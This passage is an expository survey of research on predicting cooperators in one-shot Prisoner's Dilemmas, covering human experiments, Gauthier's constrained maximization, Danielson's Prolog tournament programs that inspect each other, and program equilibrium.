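Combining all six experiments gives an odds ratio of 2.19, with a 95% interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Sparks and colleagues describe this as a small effect. The results vary across experiments by more than sampling error would explain. The first of their own experiments found no ability to predict cooperation, perhaps because it had the largest groups and so gave each player less time with each partner. Their third found the strongest ability, but its players knew their partners would learn their choices. That makes it a poorer test of one-shot cooperation,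 since a defector might have to face the partner again. Without it, the combined odds ratio is 1.99.

Even in the other experiments, participants may not have felt they were playing a one-shot game. Two students who have just talked for half an hour may expect to meet again, despite any promise of anonymity. That expectation could lead more people to cooperate, though Sparks and colleagues see no clear reason why it should make predictions more accurate.

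The combined figure is too low in one respect, because it leaves out players who openly announced that they would defect. In every known case, their partners believed them and correctly predicted defection.

### Small talk, photographs and game shows

In all six experiments the players knew during the conversation that a Prisoner's Dilemma was coming. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, object that this turns the task into detecting liars rather than defectors. They invited 105 students to a study of small talk, had them chat for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three, and only then told them about the game. Each player could keep $3 or transfer it to a partner, in which case the experimenters doubled it. The possible payoffs were therefore $9, $6, $3 and nothing, three times the cap payoffs. Players also earned $1 for each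 correct prediction.

Players cooperated in 136 of 206 decisions, or 66%. They could not predict better than chance who would cooperate with them, or how their two partners would treat each other. Another 105 people watched videos of the conversations. The 35 who knew in advance that they would have to predict choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma also did no better than chance. The 70 who did not know came closest to beating chance, but their predictions were significantly accurate only for people of the opposite sex. People who judged the same decision did not tend to agree with each other.

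Manson and colleagues also tested four gestures that an earlier experiment by David DeSteno and colleagues had linked to selfish choices: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. The gestures predicted neither who defected nor whom observers expected to defect.

Some evidence from unannounced games does suggest that people can predict who will cooperate. DeSteno and colleagues found that strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices better than strangers who had chatted over the internet. In a 1997 experiment by Kikuchi and colleagues, only people who were generally trusting made accurate predictions.

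Several researchers have shown people photographs or short clips of strangers and reported that something in a face or an expression predicts cooperation or honesty. For example, men with more masculine faces cooperate less on average. But Frank's theory is about signs that accompany a feeling, and the shape of a man's face, though hard to fake, is the same whether or not he feels guilty. Sparks and colleagues add that the people pictured often did not know a game would follow, so they had no reason to look trustworthy. They think predictions are less accurate when the game is a surprise or the judge has not met the person.

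Television game shows offer higher stakes and a strong motive to deceive. Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven studied one in *Promises and Cooperation* (2010) and *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012). *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) cites this work as evidence that promises predict cooperation and that people have some ability to recognize cooperators. However, the two players' choices in the show were not correlated, even though they had talked freely beforehand. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler found the same in *Split or Steal?* (2012). If players could read each other and cooperated only with cooperators, their choices should match more often than by chance.

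Belot and colleagues suggest one reason why players who can read each other might not make the same choice. When neither player cooperates, the prize money is lost, so someone who dislikes waste may cooperate because he expects the other player to defect. The lack of correlation between players' choices shows that reading each other did not bring cooperators together, but it does not prove that the players misread each other.

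### Dispositions, promises and intentions

When Rose correctly predicts that Bill will cooperate, she may have noticed a stable disposition, such as a tendency to feel guilty about cheating. She may also have believed his promise to cooperate, or noticed that he had decided to cooperate in this one game because he liked her.

Frank's theory requires a stable disposition, because evolution can only favour a trait that people carry from one encounter to the next. Gauthier's also requires one, because he argues for adopting a disposition that covers a whole class of situations. In both theories, a promise matters only as evidence that the speaker is the kind of person who keeps promises. A decision made for a single game supports neither theory, even if other people can easily detect it.

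He and colleagues designed an experiment that partly separates these possibilities. They paired 334 people in Amsterdam, excluded those who broke the rules or were friends, and analysed the choices of the remaining 276. The payoffs were €12, €8, €4 and nothing, or four times the cap payoffs. One group chose before meeting their partners. A second group saw their partners in silence for ten seconds and then chose. A third talked for two minutes but could not say anything that might turn out to be a lie about their choice, such as "I promise to cooperate". A fourth talked for two minutes about whatever they liked. Before and after the meeting, each player estimated the chance that the partner would cooperate. (Three of the silent pairs exchanged their identity cards, which gave them a commitment device of their own, and the researchers left them out.)

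| What the players could do before choosing | Share who cooperated | Average estimate for cooperators minus average estimate for defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 6 points |
| See each other | 24% | 2 points |
| Talk without promising | 43% | 16 points |
| Talk freely | 77% | 37 points |

Looking at each other did not help players predict who would cooperate. Their predictions were somewhat better when they could talk but not make promises, although with so few players the 16-point difference could be due to chance. Their predictions were much better when they could make promises. In that group, 61 of the 74 players made some kind of promise and 54 of those kept it, while only 3 of the 13 who made none cooperated.

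It is still unclear whether a promise reveals a disposition or creates an intention. In *Promises as Commitments* (2014), Ismayilov and Potters had people write promises in a trust game and delivered only some of them. People tended to keep their promises even when they knew that nobody had received them. They were about as trustworthy when their messages could not concern the game, so Ismayilov and Potters concluded that trustworthy people are more likely to promise. He et al. think promising also has an effect of its own, because far more of their players cooperated when they could promise than when they could only talk.

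They estimated the size of this effect from the players' beliefs. Among people who were equally optimistic about their partners, those who had talked freely cooperated more often. Based on their beliefs alone, about 62% of those who had talked freely would have cooperated, but 77% did. Of the increase from 21% to 77%, they attribute these 15 percentage points to commitment and the other 41 (74% of the increase) to "type recognition". But this figure measures how much more optimistic players became, not how accurate they were. If a friendly chat had made everyone trust everyone, including defectors, the resulting increase in cooperation would also count as type recognition. Players also gave their second estimate after choosing, so some may have adjusted it to justify their choice.

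He and colleagues also had every player make 24 decisions about dividing money with a stranger, and used these to classify each player as selfish or social. Among those who chose before meeting anyone, social players were about 41 percentage points more likely to cooperate, after allowing for other differences. The gap was only 14 points among those who talked freely, and it disappeared among those who talked without promising. So people predicted most accurately in a setting where this stable trait made much less difference to behavior.

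That result fits poorly with Frank's view that cooperators and defectors differ in their lasting emotional make-up. It fits better with Gauthier's view, because a constrained maximizer need not be generous. Many of the selfish players behaved rather like constrained maximizers. They kept most of their money from an anonymous stranger, but after meeting their partner, they cooperated more the more they expected the partner to cooperate, and they kept 84% of their promises. A single game cannot show whether they would behave this way in other situations.

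In the small-talk experiment, Manson and colleagues found that players cooperated more with attractive partners. Players who scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits were less likely to cooperate with partners who had often interrupted them, or with whom they had found nothing in common. This makes prediction harder, because a stable conditional disposition can still lead to different acts towards different people. To predict what Bill will do, Rose has to know what he thinks of her as well as what he is like.

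### Rough values for p and q

None of these researchers compares the accuracy of the predictions with Gauthier's condition, so the estimates below are rough calculations from their published figures. The estimates treat players who cooperated as constrained maximizers and players who defected as straightforward maximizers, and they assume that a player gives whenever she predicts cooperation. In Gauthier's formula, p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other. With the cap payoffs, p can instead be the chance that one constrained maximizer trusts another, whether or not the trust is mutual. Giving lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so when two constrained maximizers meet, each gains p on average. The formula then covers the one-sided encounters that Franssen said Gauthier had left out. As before, q is the chance that a constrained maximizer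 trusts a straightforward one, r is the share of constrained maximizers, and p/q must exceed 1 + 1/r.

The combined odds ratio of 2.19 is far too low for constraint, which requires a p/q of 3 in an evenly divided population and more than 2 even if nearly everyone is constrained. If players trust 80% of cooperators, an odds ratio of 2.19 implies that they also trust about 65% of defectors, so p/q is only 1.2. If they trust only half the cooperators, they trust 31% of defectors and p/q is 1.6. Players who trust 80% of cooperators would need an odds ratio of 11 to reach a p/q of 3. At 3.57, the top of the 95% interval, their p/q would be 1.5.

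We can use the players' average estimates in the Amsterdam experiment as values for p and q if we assume that a player who puts the chance of cooperation at 60% gives 60% of the time.

| What the players could do | r | p | q | p/q | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See each other | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Talk without promising | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Talk freely | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

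Free conversation brings the players fairly close to the required ratio, partly because it makes predictions more accurate and partly because so many people cooperate. The players would have done better by trusting anyone who made a promise. Of the 57 cooperators, 54 promised, and so did 7 of the 17 defectors. This gives a p of 0.95 and a q of 0.41, for a ratio of 2.30, almost exactly what the condition requires. A constrained maximizer who followed this rule could expect 1.635 in cap payoffs, and a straightforward maximizer 1.634. But the rule works only as long as most defectors don't promise. If the other ten defectors had also promised, q would have been 1.

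Gauthier's condition concerns how well constrained maximizers read others, and an average over all players may hide differences in skill. Brosig found that cooperative players made somewhat better predictions. In Amsterdam, after free conversation, social players' estimates were 52 points higher for cooperators than for defectors, compared with a gap of 31 points for selfish players. Both types were equally optimistic on average, so p is about 0.82 and q about 0.30 for the social players. The ratio of p to q, 2.7, is high enough to meet Gauthier's condition, but there were only 23 social players.

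Treating every defector as a straightforward maximizer is also questionable, because a constrained maximizer who distrusts her partner defects too. After free conversation, both players cooperated in 25 pairs, both defected in 5, and only one cooperated in the other 7. We would expect these outcomes if 82% of the players were constrained, always trusted each other and trusted 65% of the straightforward players. The ratio of the two trust rates would then be 1.5, below the 2.2 that constraint requires. But we would expect the same outcomes if 90% were constrained, trusted each other 91% of the time and trusted 34% of the straightforward players. The ratio would then be 2.7, above the required 2.1. We cannot tell from the choices alone which is closer to the truth.

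### Whether defectors earn more

A more direct test is to compare the earnings of selfish players and conditional cooperators. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, did this in an experiment where people met face to face and could make promises before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The title refers to a thought experiment in biology in which altruists all have a green beard and so can find each other. The players predicted each other's choices better than chance, but the selfish players still earned more. Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that evolution would favour the selfish players, and that accurate prediction is not enough to support a theory like Frank's.

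They also argue that conditional cooperation itself makes choices predictable. If Bill cooperates when he expects Rose to, and Rose knows she has convinced him that she will cooperate, she can predict his choice without reading his face. She only needs to know that most people respond this way.

The Amsterdam figures show a similar pattern. Converted into cap payoffs, the average earnings were as follows.

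| What the players could do | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing before choosing | 0.33 | 1.45 |
| See each other | 0.67 | 1.43 |
| Talk without promising | 1.03 | 1.73 |
| Talk freely | 1.75 | 1.82 |

Defectors earned more than cooperators in every group, but cooperators earned almost as much when players could talk freely, because they were more often paired with other cooperators. In that group, 81% of pairs made matching choices, compared with the 65% expected if players had chosen independently.

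In *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, published in the same journal issue, Frank (2005) replied that neither the theoretical arguments nor the experiment threatened his hypothesis. It helps his case that his model concerns people who can choose their partners, while the experimenter assigned partners to the players in these experiments.

Being able to choose partners does not save cooperators if predictions are poor. In the version of Frank's model with unreliable signs, cooperators die out if 90% of them and 20% of defectors show the sign. At the accuracy that Sparks and colleagues found, a sign shown by 90% of cooperators would also appear in about 80% of defectors. Frank would have to argue that people read their friends and colleagues far better than they read strangers after half an hour. The few acquaintances in Brosig's experiment predicted each other perfectly, but acquaintances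 in the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues did no better than chance.

People also have to use what they detect to choose partners. Sparks and colleagues asked their players whom they would like to play with again, and found only weak evidence that they preferred the people they expected to cooperate.

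## Danielson's programs that test each other before they play

Strangers who have talked for half an hour still judge each other's dispositions too poorly for constraint to benefit them. Danielson avoided this problem by replacing people with computer programs, which other programs can examine without error. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he wrote Gauthier's dispositions as short programs, let them test each other before they moved, and compared their scores in tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma and other games.

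Danielson wanted to show that moral players do better than amoral ones, judged by their payoffs alone. He called this a "fundamental" justification of morality, meaning one that doesn't rely on any moral concepts (quoted in Viminitz 1996, *No Place to Hide*). He made his players purely self-interested because they are the hardest case, without claiming that people are like that. If constraint benefits even these players, it should be easier to justify to anyone else.

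### Why a single round

The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already made such tournaments famous. He invited experts to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, won twice. According to *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994), Danielson spent most of a weekend on a program he was sure would beat Tit for Tat, but it failed.

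Danielson didn't count Tit for Tat as moral, because its gains in later rounds make up for what it gives up by cooperating. Like Gauthier, he judged morality by a single encounter. Players in a single encounter have no past moves to respond to, so he let them respond to each other's strategies.

A player who knows the other's strategy can predict the other's move, but must still choose a move. If Bill's program establishes that Rose's will give, it can still give or keep. So this knowledge doesn't take the interest out of the game, though Philipps admits that it may seem to.

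### The game and the players

Hume's example of the farmers shows that moving in turn doesn't by itself produce cooperation. If Bill moves first and Rose sees his move, she can follow one of four rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these rules to write the sequential game as a table.

| | Rose always gives | Rose always keeps | Rose copies Bill | Rose does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
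| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Bill should give if Rose copies him and keep in the other three cases. Rose never does worse by always keeping, and in the only equilibrium both keep. The same holds if a referee decides at random who moves first.

If Bill can read Rose's rule before he moves, she has a reason to be a copier, just as the guilt-prone person benefited when others could see her guilt. Danielson builds this kind of reading into the players, which are programs that can contain lines allowing other programs to read and run them.

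Danielson wrote the players in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog program is a collection of facts and rules, and running it means checking whether a statement follows from them. One player's rules can refer to what another player would do, so "give to Rose if Rose gives to me" is almost a working program. To find Bill's move, the computer checks whether "Rose gives to Bill" follows from Rose's rules.

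Four players matter most for the argument.

| Player | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Give to everyone |
| Unconditional defector | Keep from everyone |
| Conditional cooperator | Give to those who would give in return |
| Reciprocal cooperator | Give to those who would give in return, but only if they would otherwise keep |

The conditional cooperator is Danielson's version of the constrained maximizer, without Gauthier's conditions about fair bargains. The reciprocal cooperator is his own proposal. As Philipps explains, Danielson found that Gauthier's player is not fully rational. If the other player will give no matter what you do, you gain nothing by giving in return, so a player who accepts constraints only for its own benefit should keep.

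Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants. One always charges a fair price, though he doesn't give his goods away. The other charges a fair price only to customers who bargain for it. Both deal fairly with customers who insist on it, but only the second overcharges a trusting customer.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can also enter. It never has to predict anything, but it defects against conditional and reciprocal cooperators, which would have cooperated with it, and even against a program that has the same rule written differently.

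### Two programs that wait for each other

Suppose Bill and Rose both submit conditional cooperators. Bill's program runs Rose's to test whether it would give. Rose's program must run the same test on Bill's, which then runs Rose's again. The tests never end, so neither program makes a move.

The rules leave the answer open, so a faster computer wouldn't help. Each program must do what the other does, and they satisfy this whether both give or both keep. Two reciprocal cooperators face the same difficulty. Writers on Gauthier call it the coherence problem, and Viminitz examines two proposed solutions, one by the philosopher Richmond Campbell and the other by Danielson.

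Nigel Howard's stacked games avoid the loop by giving the two players rules of different levels. In his cooperative equilibrium at the third level, one player copies the other, who gives only to a copier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the second player's rule is in effect reciprocal cooperation. But Bill and Rose would still have to decide who copies and who reciprocates, since the game doesn't specify this.

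As a designer, Danielson needs one program that can play either part, including against a copy of itself, and he is free to depart from the exact rule to get it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote approximations of both the conditional and the reciprocal cooperator that cooperate with themselves. Some pairings with other programs remain "incoherent", meaning that the programs loop forever and never move.

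The simplest way to avoid the loop is to add a line that makes a program give if the other program's text matches its own. Bill's conditional cooperator then gives to Rose's without running it, because their texts match. This prevents the loop when a program meets a copy of itself, but not when a conditional cooperator meets a reciprocal cooperator, because their texts differ.

The sequential game offers a way to handle that meeting. Say that Bill's conditional cooperator moves first and Rose's reciprocal cooperator moves second.

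1. Bill's program tests how Rose's would respond if it gave.
2. To answer, Rose's program has to establish whether Bill's would have given anyway. It runs Bill's program against a stand-in that always keeps.
3. Bill's program keeps when it meets the stand-in, because the stand-in would not give in return.
4. Rose's program can therefore conclude that Bill's gives only because it expects a return, so it will return the favour.
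5. Bill's program gives, and Rose's gives too.

The tests end because the stand-in's behaviour doesn't depend on anyone else's. If Bill had sent an unconditional cooperator, it would have given even to the stand-in, and Rose's program would have kept her cap. Later writers have also avoided the loop by using mathematical proof instead of running the other program.

### A round robin with the caps

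In a round robin, every program meets every other program and a copy of itself once each. The scores below are a worked example, not Danielson's own tournament scores. They follow from the four rules and the cap payoffs, assuming that every pair reaches a move.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
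| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The conditional and reciprocal cooperators score higher than the defector because they cooperate with each other and with themselves. The reciprocal cooperator comes first only because it defects against the unconditional cooperator, which still cooperates. Without the unconditional cooperator, the conditional and reciprocal cooperators tie at 5 and the defector gets 3.

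Danielson's results, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them, follow the same pattern. His conditional cooperator cooperates with itself and with the unconditional cooperator, and defects on the defector. His reciprocal cooperator does as well as the conditional cooperator when playing against the defector, the conditional cooperator or itself, and does better against the unconditional cooperator. According to the encyclopedia, the conditional cooperator seems certain to get at least the payoff for mutual defection whenever it manages to move.

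Self-play contributes more to these totals than it might seem. If programs don't meet copies of themselves, the conditional cooperator drops to 5, the same as the defector, while the reciprocal cooperator gets 6. A designer has good reason to include self-play to learn how a program would do if many people adopted it, but not if only one copy will ever exist.

Adding the program that cooperates only with its own copies changes the order again. It gets 3 from the unconditional cooperator, 2 from itself and 1 from each of the others, for a total of 8. The reciprocal cooperator scores 9, the conditional cooperator also scores 8, the defector scores 7, and the unconditional cooperator stays at 4. So a program that only checks whether the other program's text matches its own can do as well as Gauthier's player, if it has another program to exploit.

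### The moral monster

Gauthier replied that Danielson's reciprocal cooperator was a "moral monster", because it gives up its cap when it gains by doing so and keeps it when the other player is sure to cooperate anyway. According to Philipps, Danielson devoted much of the middle of the book to the dispute and argued that reciprocal cooperation is also better for society, though he could have answered that he was interested only in scores.

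Danielson argues that defectors survive by exploiting unconditional cooperators, so anyone who supports unconditional cooperators also indirectly supports defectors. Conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators survive by cooperating with them, whereas reciprocal cooperators exploit them. As reciprocal cooperation spreads, the unconditional cooperators disappear, and so do the defectors, who have nobody left to exploit.

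Under the cap payoffs, everyone in a population of conditional and unconditional cooperators with no defectors gets 2, so neither type has an advantage and their shares can drift by chance. If unconditional cooperators come to make up 60%, a defector who arrives gets 3 from each of them and 1 from everyone else, an average of 2.2. That is more than anyone else gets, so defectors can invade.

If the other 40% are reciprocal cooperators, the defecting newcomer again gets 2.2, but the reciprocal cooperators get 2.6 and the unconditional cooperators only 1.2. The reciprocal cooperators increase, the unconditional ones decline, and the defector falls behind the reciprocal cooperators. In this model a reciprocal cooperator always earns at least as much as a defector, however many unconditional cooperators there are.

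This protection lowers the average payoff, however. An unconditional cooperator and a conditional cooperator get 4 between them, but a reciprocal cooperator exploits an unconditional one, and the two get 3 between them. In the mixed population just described, the average payoff is 2 with conditional cooperators and 1.76 with reciprocal ones. The loss falls entirely on the unconditional cooperators, and it occurs even if no defector ever arrives.

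Philipps objects to the form of the argument. He compares it to killing all the rabbits in a field so that the foxes will starve. Applied to people, he says, the same reasoning would justify eliminating the careless to reduce the income of profiteers, or getting rid of asylum-seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He says no state that reasoned like this would keep any moral standing, and concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed.

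He nonetheless thinks Danielson's work deserves attention, because lawyers and politicians use arguments of this kind. Jeremy Bentham defended usury on similar grounds in the late eighteenth century, arguing that usurers shake people out of their sluggishness and teach them to look after themselves. Liberals influenced by such reasoning ended criminal punishment for usury in Germany. The criminal code of 1871 did not mention usury, though that soon changed.

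Philipps's objection is to what the scores are supposed to justify, not to Danielson's claim that the reciprocal cooperator scores highest. If most people would consider the best-scoring player immoral, then either payoffs don't justify morality or the morality they justify leaves out part of what people mean by the word. Viminitz seems to read Danielson the second way when he sums up the view as nice guys finishing first, though "not necessarily the nicest guys".

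### Copying a better rule

In Danielson's argument, unconditional cooperators disappear because they do badly. The third part of his book considers less rigid players, and his approach promotes copying principles as well as testing. An exploited player that can adopt someone else's rule needn't disappear. After losing a cap to a reciprocal cooperator, an unconditional cooperator could become conditional, and the two would then exchange caps and get 2 each. Exploitation would then work more like a harsh lesson than like the farmer's treatment of his rabbits. But an unconditional cooperator would gain by changing its rule even if it had met only defectors, so it could learn the lesson without being exploited by another cooperator.

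Copying can also go wrong. In a round robin with three unconditional cooperators, one defector and one conditional cooperator, the defector wins with 11, ahead of the conditional cooperator with 9 and the unconditional ones with 8. If everyone copies the winner, the next tournament has five defectors who get 5 each, less than anyone got in the first. To choose which rule to copy, players need to predict how each will do once others have copied it too.

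### What information costs

Danielson's programs read each other perfectly, but reading takes work, and he devotes a chapter to the work of getting information. It matters to his dispute with Gauthier because a reciprocal cooperator has to check more than a conditional cooperator does. A conditional cooperator checks only whether the other player would give in return. If so, a reciprocal cooperator must also check whether the other player would give even if it got nothing back.

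If each of these tests subtracts t from the tester's score, the conditional cooperator's total in the round robin of four is 7 − 4t, because it runs one test on each opponent. The reciprocal cooperator needs one test for the defector and two for each of the others, so its total is 8 − 7t. The defector tests nobody, so its total stays at 6.

| Cost of a test | Defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
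|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.9 |

The defector leads once the deduction for each test, t, exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. If there are no unconditional cooperators, the conditional cooperator gets 5 − 3t and the reciprocal cooperator 5 − 5t, so Gauthier's player beats Danielson's whenever t is above zero. The reciprocal cooperator's second test raises its score only if there are enough unconditional cooperators to exploit. If reciprocal cooperators drive them out, the second test only lowers their own scores.

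The conditional cooperator has a similar weakness. In a population without defectors, an unconditional cooperator gets 2 and a conditional cooperator gets 2 − t, so cooperators who don't test will increase until defectors can invade. Frank's population likewise reached its balance because some cooperators stopped scrutinizing their partners.

### Chicken

Danielson insists that the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't the only game that matters for morality. He also has his players compete at Chicken, named after a contest in which two young drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, they may both die. Philipps illustrates the same game with two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike as a storm approaches. If both reinforce the dike, it holds and neither loses much time. If only one does, it still holds, but he loses much more time while his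 neighbour loses none. If neither does, the sea floods both farms.

With payoffs like those of the caps, a farmer gets 3 if only the other works, 2 if both work, 1 if he works alone and 0 if nobody works. The two lowest payoffs are swapped from the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a farmer who is sure his neighbour will stay at home should work.

In a round robin of Chicken, the reciprocal cooperator wins with a total of 7. The conditional and unconditional cooperators get 6 each, and the defector gets only 3 because it scores only against the unconditional cooperator. But when the conditional and reciprocal cooperators meet the defector, they stay at home and get 0, although they would get 1 by working alone. If the reciprocal cooperator gives in to the defector by working alone, its total rises from 7 to 8 and the defector's rises from 3 to 6.

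Deciding whether to give in, or acquiesce in Danielson's term, is therefore much harder than any choice the same players face in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a population where everyone gives in to defectors and works with everyone else, a defector gets 3 from every neighbour who gives in. Defectors do better than the others until they make up half the population, when everyone averages 1.5, compared with 2 if everyone worked. If nobody gave in, a defector would get nothing and would have no reason to remain one. But as long as some defectors remain, each farmer does better by giving in and leaving the deterrence to his neighbours.

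According to Philipps, a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma gets others to cooperate by promising to cooperate, while in Chicken it is rational to cooperate with someone who credibly threatens to defect. Readable dispositions make both promises and threats more credible, so they help bullies as much as reliable partners. If Bill can see that Rose's program will stay at home whatever happens, his best reply is to do all the work.

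The conditional cooperator, who cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors, also looks less admirable in Chicken. Philipps calls this player "reliable" in the Prisoner's Dilemma but "righteous" in Chicken, where he drives into an intersection on a green light even though he sees another car coming from the side. A player who defects on cooperators and cooperates with defectors would do badly in a Prisoner's Dilemma but does well in Chicken. Philipps suggests that the law has more reason to intervene in situations like Chicken, because fewer ways of playing them are both moral and rational.

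The coherence problem also arises in Chicken when a bully meets a conditional cooperator, because the bully does the opposite of what its opponent does and the conditional cooperator copies its opponent.

### The choice of entrants

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the criteria of success for Danielson's programs as somewhat vague, because scores in a tournament depend on who takes part. In Howard's games, one can compare a rule with every alternative at the same level. Danielson allows any program, so there is no complete list of opponents, and he can show only that some programs do well against many others. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about Axelrod's tournaments, where no strategy could have scored highest in every possible group of competitors.

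Among the four players in the round robin, the reciprocal cooperator always scores at least as high as each of the others, no matter how many copies of each take part. The conditional cooperator falls behind the defector whenever unconditional cooperators outnumber the conditional and reciprocal ones combined.

Adding a new kind of entrant can also take away the reciprocal cooperator's lead. A "guardian" gives to anyone who would give to an unconditional cooperator and keeps from everyone else. Guardians therefore cooperate with conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators and each other, but not with reciprocal cooperators. If two guardians join the original four entrants, the totals are as follows.

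| Player | Total |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 11 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 10 |
| Each guardian | 10 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 8 |
| Unconditional defector | 8 |

Gauthier's conditional cooperator now wins, because the guardians can see that the reciprocal cooperator exploits unconditional cooperators and refuse to deal with it. Gauthier could therefore reply to Danielson, without calling anyone a monster, that exploiting unconditional cooperators is an advantage only if other programs that can read the exploiter's code still deal with it. But the guardians score less than the conditional cooperator, which benefits from their policy without helping to enforce it.

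One could try to avoid choosing entrants by including every rule of a certain kind. In the sequential game, a rule that doesn't read the other player consists of a first move and one of Rose's four responses, so there are eight such rules. If all eight play each other, the rule that always keeps has the highest average, 2. Giving first and then copying averages 1.25, and always giving averages 1. Defection wins in this field because no player can read the others. Danielson's result needs players that can read, and enough others whose cooperation depends on what they read.

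The ranking also depends on the payoffs and the scoring method. If mutual cooperation with the caps were worth 1.6 instead of 2, the original round robin would give the defector 6 and the conditional cooperator 5.8, although the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the round robin were scored by wins against individual opponents instead of total payoffs, the defector and the reciprocal cooperator would tie for first, since each beats only the unconditional cooperator and loses to nobody.

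Rapoport, Seale and Colman's *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015) found the same sensitivity in Axelrod's tournaments. They reanalysed data from the first tournament and some more recent data, and concluded that Tit for Tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the payoffs. Tit for Tat's reputation as a good general strategy had rested largely on those tournaments.

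Danielson acknowledges a broader version of the problem in a later encyclopedia entry, also called *Artificial Morality*, where he says the main criticism of all simulation is that it can make assumptions hard to find and criticize. His own programs are short, and anyone who reads Prolog can see what they do, but readers can more easily overlook that the list of players is also an assumption.

### Evolving programs and lower expectations

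Evolution can generate opponents without anyone picking them by hand. Philipps suggested this in 1994, when he proposed treating moral rules like strings of chromosomes that split and recombine. Danielson used a related technique, genetic programming, in his contribution to *Modeling Rationality, Morality, and Evolution* (1998), which he edited. The computer starts with many varied programs, lets them play, and builds the next generation by recombining parts of the more successful ones. The designer still chooses the game and the instructions programs can be built from, but no longer decides which strategies will meet.

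Danielson's encyclopedia entry describes a similar approach by Binmore, in which researchers build every possible player up to a certain complexity and let evolution test them. Danielson thinks such experiments are especially useful in ethics, where supporters of rival theories have long disagreed. Researchers can see which of many simple agents survive instead of working out how a perfect agent would act.

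By then he expected less from the results. He writes that in his 1992 book he expected ethics to solve problems that game theorists consider impossible, such as cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Binmore and the philosopher Brian Skyrms had since lowered his expectations. A strategy's success in a tournament shows at most that it is an equilibrium, and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many equilibria. The task is therefore to choose among many principles that could each serve as a society's norm, which is harder than searching for the best one.

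The entry also separates two purposes that the 1992 tournaments could serve. Success in a tournament is a reasonable test for the engineering task of building programs that cooperate, but understanding human morality requires evidence that people work in the same way. Danielson draws a comparison with the chess computer Deep Blue, which was an engineering success but didn't show how people play chess. As a clear case of science, he cites Peter Kollock's work in the 1998 collection. Kollock used human subjects to test a model in which people cooperate because they perceive social dilemmas as assurance games.

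Danielson (2002) returned to the conflict between different kinds of cooperator in *Competition among cooperators*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper starts from experiments on bargaining and public goods. The economist David Levine had argued that neither self-interest nor altruism explains how people behave in these experiments. People seem to care more about others whom they perceive as altruistic.

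Preferences of this kind depend on reading the other player, much as MacIntosh's preference for exchanging caps with like-minded people does. Suppose Bill's concern for Rose is the average of his kindness and hers, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving lowers his payoff by 1 and raises hers by 2, so he gives if his concern is above one half. If his kindness is 0.6 and hers is 0.8, his concern is 0.7 and he gives. If hers is 0.2, his concern is 0.4 and he doesn't give.

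Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan had shown that a wide variety of such reciprocal preferences could survive evolution, but conjectured that fewer would survive if reciprocal strategies competed with each other. Danielson tested this with simulated agents and found that reciprocity was necessary for the best cooperative outcomes but did not guarantee them. In some simulations, the cooperators competed for the moral high ground. In others, their preferences changed in unstable cycles, or some cooperators exploited others and a hierarchy formed.

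## Programs that read each other's full source code

In Danielson's tournaments, a program's score depended on which other programs took part. Tennenholtz proposed a test that doesn't depend on a list of entrants. Suppose Bill and Rose each submit a program. Their programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could have done better by submitting a different one while the other's stayed the same.

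Bill and Rose each choose a program. Each program receives the full text of the other and then outputs either give or keep. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. The resulting acts need not be an equilibrium of the original game, so cooperation is no longer ruled out.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program gives if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise keeps. Suppose Rose has submitted this program.

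| Bill submits | Rose's program | Bill's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Gives | 2 |
| A different program that keeps | Keeps | 1 |
| A different program that gives | Keeps | 0 |

If either Rose or Bill submits the program, the other does best by submitting a copy. Neither can get 3, because a program that would take both caps is not a copy.

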